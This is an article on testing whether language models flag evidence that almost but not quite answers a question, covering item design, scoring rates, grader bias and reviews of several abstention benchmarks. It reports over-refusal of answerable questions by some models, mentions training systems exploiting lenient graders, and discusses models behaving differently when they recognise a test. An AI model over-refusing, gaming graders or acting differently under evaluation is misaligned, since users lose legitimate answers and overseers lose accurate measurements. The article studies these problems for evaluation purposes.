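Accuracy alone does not show whether a model flags mismatches after a developer adds a check or retrains it. A model can give the right figure from memory while citing a page about another year. It can also give another year's figure and say so, which counts as an error even though it does not mislead the reader. Counting silent substitutions is not enough either, because a model that declines every question makes none but is useless.

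To tell whether a model notices that the correct answer is missing, testers need to compare its abstention rate with its rate when the answer is present. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct option with another wrong one. With the correct option present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra had both the highest initial rate and the largest rise, 11 points. The models saw no source documents, so the study did not test how they use evidence.

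The prompt can also change how often a model abstains without making it better at recognizing which questions it can answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), adding an instruction on how to abstain raised open models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that 13 models declined 272 answerable questions they had previously attempted after seeing an example of an unanswerable one. Their average F1 on those questions had been 0.70, not much below the 0.75 on the questions they kept answering.

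### Building the items

A better test is to ask the same question several times and change only the evidence. Suppose the question is how many electric buses the invented city of Orsholm had in service at the end of 2023. The answer is 412, but the city had ordered 530.

| Condition | Evidence | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | "At the end of 2023, Orsholm had 412 electric buses in service" | 412, with no flag |
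| Near-miss | "By the end of 2023, Orsholm had ordered 530 electric buses" | Orsholm had ordered 530, but the page does not give the number in service |
| Both | The two passages above, in random order | 412, with no flag |
| Matching, reworded | "On December 31, 2023, 412 battery-powered buses were running in Orsholm" | 412, with no flag |

As in the training examples about Nebraska's minimum wage, the reworded passage and the pair of passages catch a model that flags too readily. A developer could build the full test as follows:

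1. Write questions that state their whole scope, so that none is ambiguous.
2. Make each near miss by changing one qualifier, as Wang and colleagues did in MISLEADQA. Use equal numbers for entity, time, definition and population, to show which kinds the model misses.
3. In some items, move the qualifier out of the sentence. A table might list "Electric buses: 530", with a footnote that says "includes vehicles on order". The matching version needs a footnote too, or the model could learn that footnotes mean trouble.
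4. Reuse each near-miss passage as the matching passage for another question, such as how many buses Orsholm had ordered. Nothing about the passage itself then gives the answer away.
5. Use facts the model cannot know, such as invented ones or figures from unpublished documents. Ask every question once without evidence, and drop any that the model gets right.
6. Let the model reply in ordinary sentences.

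Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, show why the fourth step matters. They tested whether models notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. For each such answer, they wrote a control with the same citation but a date before the replacement, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so without the controls it would have seemed excellent at spotting outdated sources.

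A restricted answer format can keep a model from disclosing a problem it would otherwise mention. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), leading models worked from a memory that had lost some information. They never gave an outdated value as a confident answer when they could reply in prose, but they gave it 72% to 100% of the time when the answer field accepted only a number. Many products have such fields, so developers should also test the format their product uses and report those results separately.

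### Outcomes and scores

The grader should separately record what figure the reply gives and what difference it names between the evidence and the question, because a reply can do both. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) scores abstaining and attempting an answer separately. When researchers in that study changed Qwen 3.5's internal state to make it abstain more, 60% of its responses both abstained and attempted an answer, which a single label would have hidden.

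| Outcome | Evidence | Example of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching | "412" |
| Over-flag | Matching | "412, but this counts buses on order" |
| Correct flag | Near-miss | "530 on order; the page does not say how many were in service" |
| Flag naming the wrong difference | Near-miss | "530, but this is for 2022" |
| Bare abstention | Either | "I can't answer that" |
| Silent substitution | Near-miss | "530" |

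Any other wrong figure goes in a seventh category. A reply with only a general caveat, such as "530, though figures vary between sources", still counts as a silent substitution. When the model has both passages, "412, with 530 on order" counts as extra information rather than an over-flag. Zhang and colleagues measured how often search agents adopted a neighbouring question's answer, but that rate does not show whether the agents flagged it.

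In this invented example, three models each answer 100 matching and 100 near-miss items. Of the near misses, 25 change the entity, 25 the year, 25 the definition and 25 the population. Model A never flags anything. Model B gives a figure every time and adds a note that the figure is for a different year. Model C tries to distinguish matching evidence from near misses.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
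|---|---|---|---|
| **100 matching items** | | | |
| Correct answer | 96 | 0 | 91 |
| Over-flag | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| Bare abstention | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **100 near-miss items** | | | |
| Correct flag | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Flag naming the wrong difference | 0 | 75 | 6 |
| Bare abstention | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Silent substitution | 90 | 0 | 9 |

Three rates summarise the results:

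- Flag recall is the number of correct flags divided by the number of near-miss items.
- The false-flag rate is the number of over-flags divided by the number of matching items.
- The silent-substitution rate is the number of silent substitutions divided by the number of near-miss items.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag recall | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| False-flag rate | 0% | 100% | 6% |
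| Silent-substitution rate | 90% | 0% | 9% |

No single rate is enough to show whether a model can tell matching evidence from a near miss. Model A has the lowest false-flag rate and Model B has the lowest silent-substitution rate, but neither can make that distinction. If the score counted only correct answers, A would beat C by 96 to 91 out of 200. If it gave credit for any flag on a near miss, B would have perfect recall.

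A simple check is to subtract the share of matching items a model flags from the share of near misses it flags, counting a flag even if it names the wrong difference. Models A and B score 0 points, and C scores 80. A stricter score requires the right reply to both versions of a question. A and B would again get 0%, and C would get between 71% and 80%, depending on how many of its mistakes fell on the same questions.

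With 100 items of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87% for C's flag recall and about 3% to 12% for its false-flag rate. Near misses may also be much more common in the test than in real use. If 100 of every 1,000 sources were near misses, C would produce 80 correct flags, 6 flags that named the wrong difference and 54 over-flags. This means 57% of its flags would be correct, compared with 87% in the test.

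### A prompt that looked stronger and did worse

*EviScope*, from September 2026, applies the same idea to evidence that is missing or contradictory. It asks each of 40 SQuAD questions under four conditions: the supporting passage is given alone, mixed with unrelated passages, removed, or contradicted. Its strictest measure, quartet consistency, is the share of questions for which a model responds correctly under all four conditions. In the first two, the model must also cite the right document.

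The study compared two prompts on three models. The simple prompt asked for an answer with citations and allowed the model to abstain or report a conflict. The other told the model to classify the evidence as answerable, insufficient or conflicting before choosing what to do.

| Model | Prompt | Correct on answerable versions | Abstained when support was gone | Reported the conflict | All four correct |
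|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Simple | 73.8% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Classify first | 73.8% | 20% | 90% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple | 70.0% | 100% | 70% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 85.0% | 90% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Simple | 91.2% | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 91.2% | 100% | 95% | 87.5% |

Accuracy alone would have shown no difference between the prompts for Qwen and would have favored the worse one for Llama. With the classifying prompt, Qwen mostly reported a conflict when the supporting passage was missing, and Llama answered 77.5% of the questions that had conflicting evidence. The differences between prompts for these two models are unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen did better with the simple prompt on 15 questions and with the classifying prompt on one. For Llama, the counts were 13 and two. The two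 Gemini results differ by one question.

Gu and colleagues got much better results when they told models to check for missing facts, but a developer cannot know whether such a prompt will help or harm a particular model without testing it.

EviScope does not test near misses, because its insufficient version contains only unrelated passages and its conflicting version adds a false one. The set is also small, and the correct response to every conflict is to report it, whereas a real agent could settle some conflicts by checking which source is newer or more authoritative.

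### What the larger benchmarks cover

Kirichenko and colleagues grouped the datasets in AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 questions, by six situations in which a model should abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's knowledge may be out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. None of these groups isolates definitional mismatch. The near misses in SQuAD 2.0 are in the group for missing details, along with maths problems with their opening sentences removed. The out-of-date group mainly covers facts that changed after a model's training, not pages from the wrong year.

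The scoring could also give the same label to a correct flag, a bare abstention and a general caveat, although the differences matter here. Kirichenko and colleagues count "I don't know", caveats and partial answers as abstention. For questions whose answers change over time, they instruct the grading model to accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the answering model's knowledge cutoff.

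*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It takes questions that leading models could answer and alters the question or the context in one of 176 ways. The alterations fall into six types: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, requests for opinions or predictions, and "granularity mismatch". In the last type, the context has the wrong level of detail, as when someone asks for a city's average income and the context gives two people's salaries. Each type has three levels of severity. The model should still answer at the lowest level and refuse at the other two, giving a code for the reason.

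Granularity mismatch was the hardest type. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score, 31.1%, while scores for missing information ranged from 76% to 98% across models. In many of the failures, the model refused to answer but gave missing information as the reason. That reason is sometimes defensible. In one benchmark pattern, the question covers a company's growth over a decade but the data includes sales for only two years, so eight years of figures are missing.

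The type covers only part of definitional mismatch. It includes using a city's figure to answer a question about a country, but not confusing two townships with the same name or using web traffic to answer a question about phones. The models also had to choose between answering and giving a refusal code, so they could not report the nearest figure with a note.

RefusalBench shows why tests should include harmless differences. GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it refused 62.8% of those it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini leaned the other way, wrongly answering 21.5% and wrongly refusing 17.8%. Some newer models are also too cautious. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. In a separate recognition task, however, GPT-6 Astra abstained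 in 38.8% of runs on questions that had an answer. It declined 25 of these questions every time, although Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly in all three attempts.

### Grading the replies

A program can grade a number or a fixed code, but a person or another model has to grade flags written in ordinary sentences. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. A grader with a 12% error rate would be too inaccurate to measure Model C's false-flag rate of 6%.

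Their grading prompt also shows the model whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that this label may be wrong. The label could influence the grade. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) still used the same prompt in November 2026. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given the documents alone, but only one when an incomplete record listed the old documents as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. Graders should therefore not know which condition a reply came from.

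Several studies suggest that model graders would be too kind to vague caveats and silent substitutions:

- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a grader often accepted generic legal answers that people had marked down for leaving out a specific body, such as a ministry. It also marked down answers with more detail than the official one, which is a danger for flags because a flag adds detail.
- In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a grader failed to point out missing warnings, even though its prompt told it to look for them. A silent substitution is an omission of this kind.
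- *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that gave 4 out of 5 to code that silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling. The paper points out that leniency is a consistent bias, so a system in training can learn to exploit it.

Asking the grader narrow questions reduces these risks. The grader can copy out the figure and any difference the reply states, and a program can check these against the qualifier the developer changed, as in training. Shah and colleagues scored their test similarly, counting a fault as caught only if the model said the cited document had been replaced. People should check a sample of every outcome, including the rare ones.

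The answer key can also be wrong or incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a system that appeared to have wrongly identified 181 provisions of state law. In 135 of those cases the system was right, and the official compilation used as the answer key had missed the provision. Many of the 44 cases labelled as reasoning errors arose because the instructions did not say whether to count laws that were still in the code but no longer had any effect.

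### Deciding which differences matter

The annotators of MISSCI often disagreed about how to classify a mismatch, and people will also disagree about whether a mismatch is worth mentioning. The developer should decide which mismatches are worth mentioning before testing any model. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to dismiss the ones a favoured model missed as trivial.

One way to decide which mismatches need a flag is to set a tolerance for the relative difference, |*v(s′)* − *v(s)*| ÷ |*v(s)*|, where *v(s)* is the true value for the question and *v(s′)* is the value in the near miss. For the buses, this is 118 ÷ 412, or about 29%. If Orsholm had 201,000 people on April 1 and 201,400 on July 1, using the July figure for April would be off by 0.2%. With a tolerance of 2%, the test would require a flag for the buses and count a flag for the population as an over-flag. For items near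 the limit, say between 1% and 4%, the test could accept either reply or leave the items out of the main score.

For a yes-or-no question, the test is whether the difference could change the answer. In one harmless RefusalBench item, the question is whether a lake is larger than 90 square kilometres. The context gives an approximate area of 100 and an official area of 98, so the answer is yes either way.

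A tolerance based only on the true values would sometimes reward luck. If Orsholm had ordered 415 buses, the near miss would be within 1% of the right answer, but a model that saw only the orders could not know that. The developer should therefore consider how far apart the two values could plausibly be, given what the model has read. If the page shows the population growing by about 0.5% a year, the model can use the previous year's figure without a flag under a 2% tolerance. A different city or a different definition should require a flag unless the evidence shows how the two values are related.

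The question should say what the figure is for, since it would be unfair to penalise a model for breaking a limit it was not given. A developer could ask the same question twice, once for a rough estimate and once for a contract that depends on the exact number. A model that judges materiality correctly should flag a 3% difference only in the second case.

Several people should label each item independently before the test. How often they agree depends on what they have to decide. In *EviScope*, two annotators agreed on the expected response in 99.4% of cases, but on whether an answer or citation was valid in only 74.4%, mainly because they used "no", "unclear" and "not applicable" differently when the evidence conflicted. Items should be scored separately if people still disagree about whether the mismatch matters, since neither flagging it nor leaving it unflagged is clearly wrong.

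### When a model recognises the test

A model may be more careful if it detects that it is being tested, and the test described above has several giveaways. Orsholm does not exist, the passages are short and tidy, and half of them are near misses. A model that has learned to recognize such tests could flag mismatches there and still substitute silently in ordinary work. AbstentionBench, RefusalBench and EviScope do not measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

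Real reports published after the model's training, or a company's internal documents, would look more natural than invented facts. The developer can place a few near misses among many ordinary tasks, inside pages of normal length, with no instruction to check scope. If the model flags far fewer mismatches there than in the short test, on items of similar difficulty, the short test overstates how often it will flag them in use. Longer pages are also harder to read, so the developer should put some matching items in them and check whether accuracy falls on those too.
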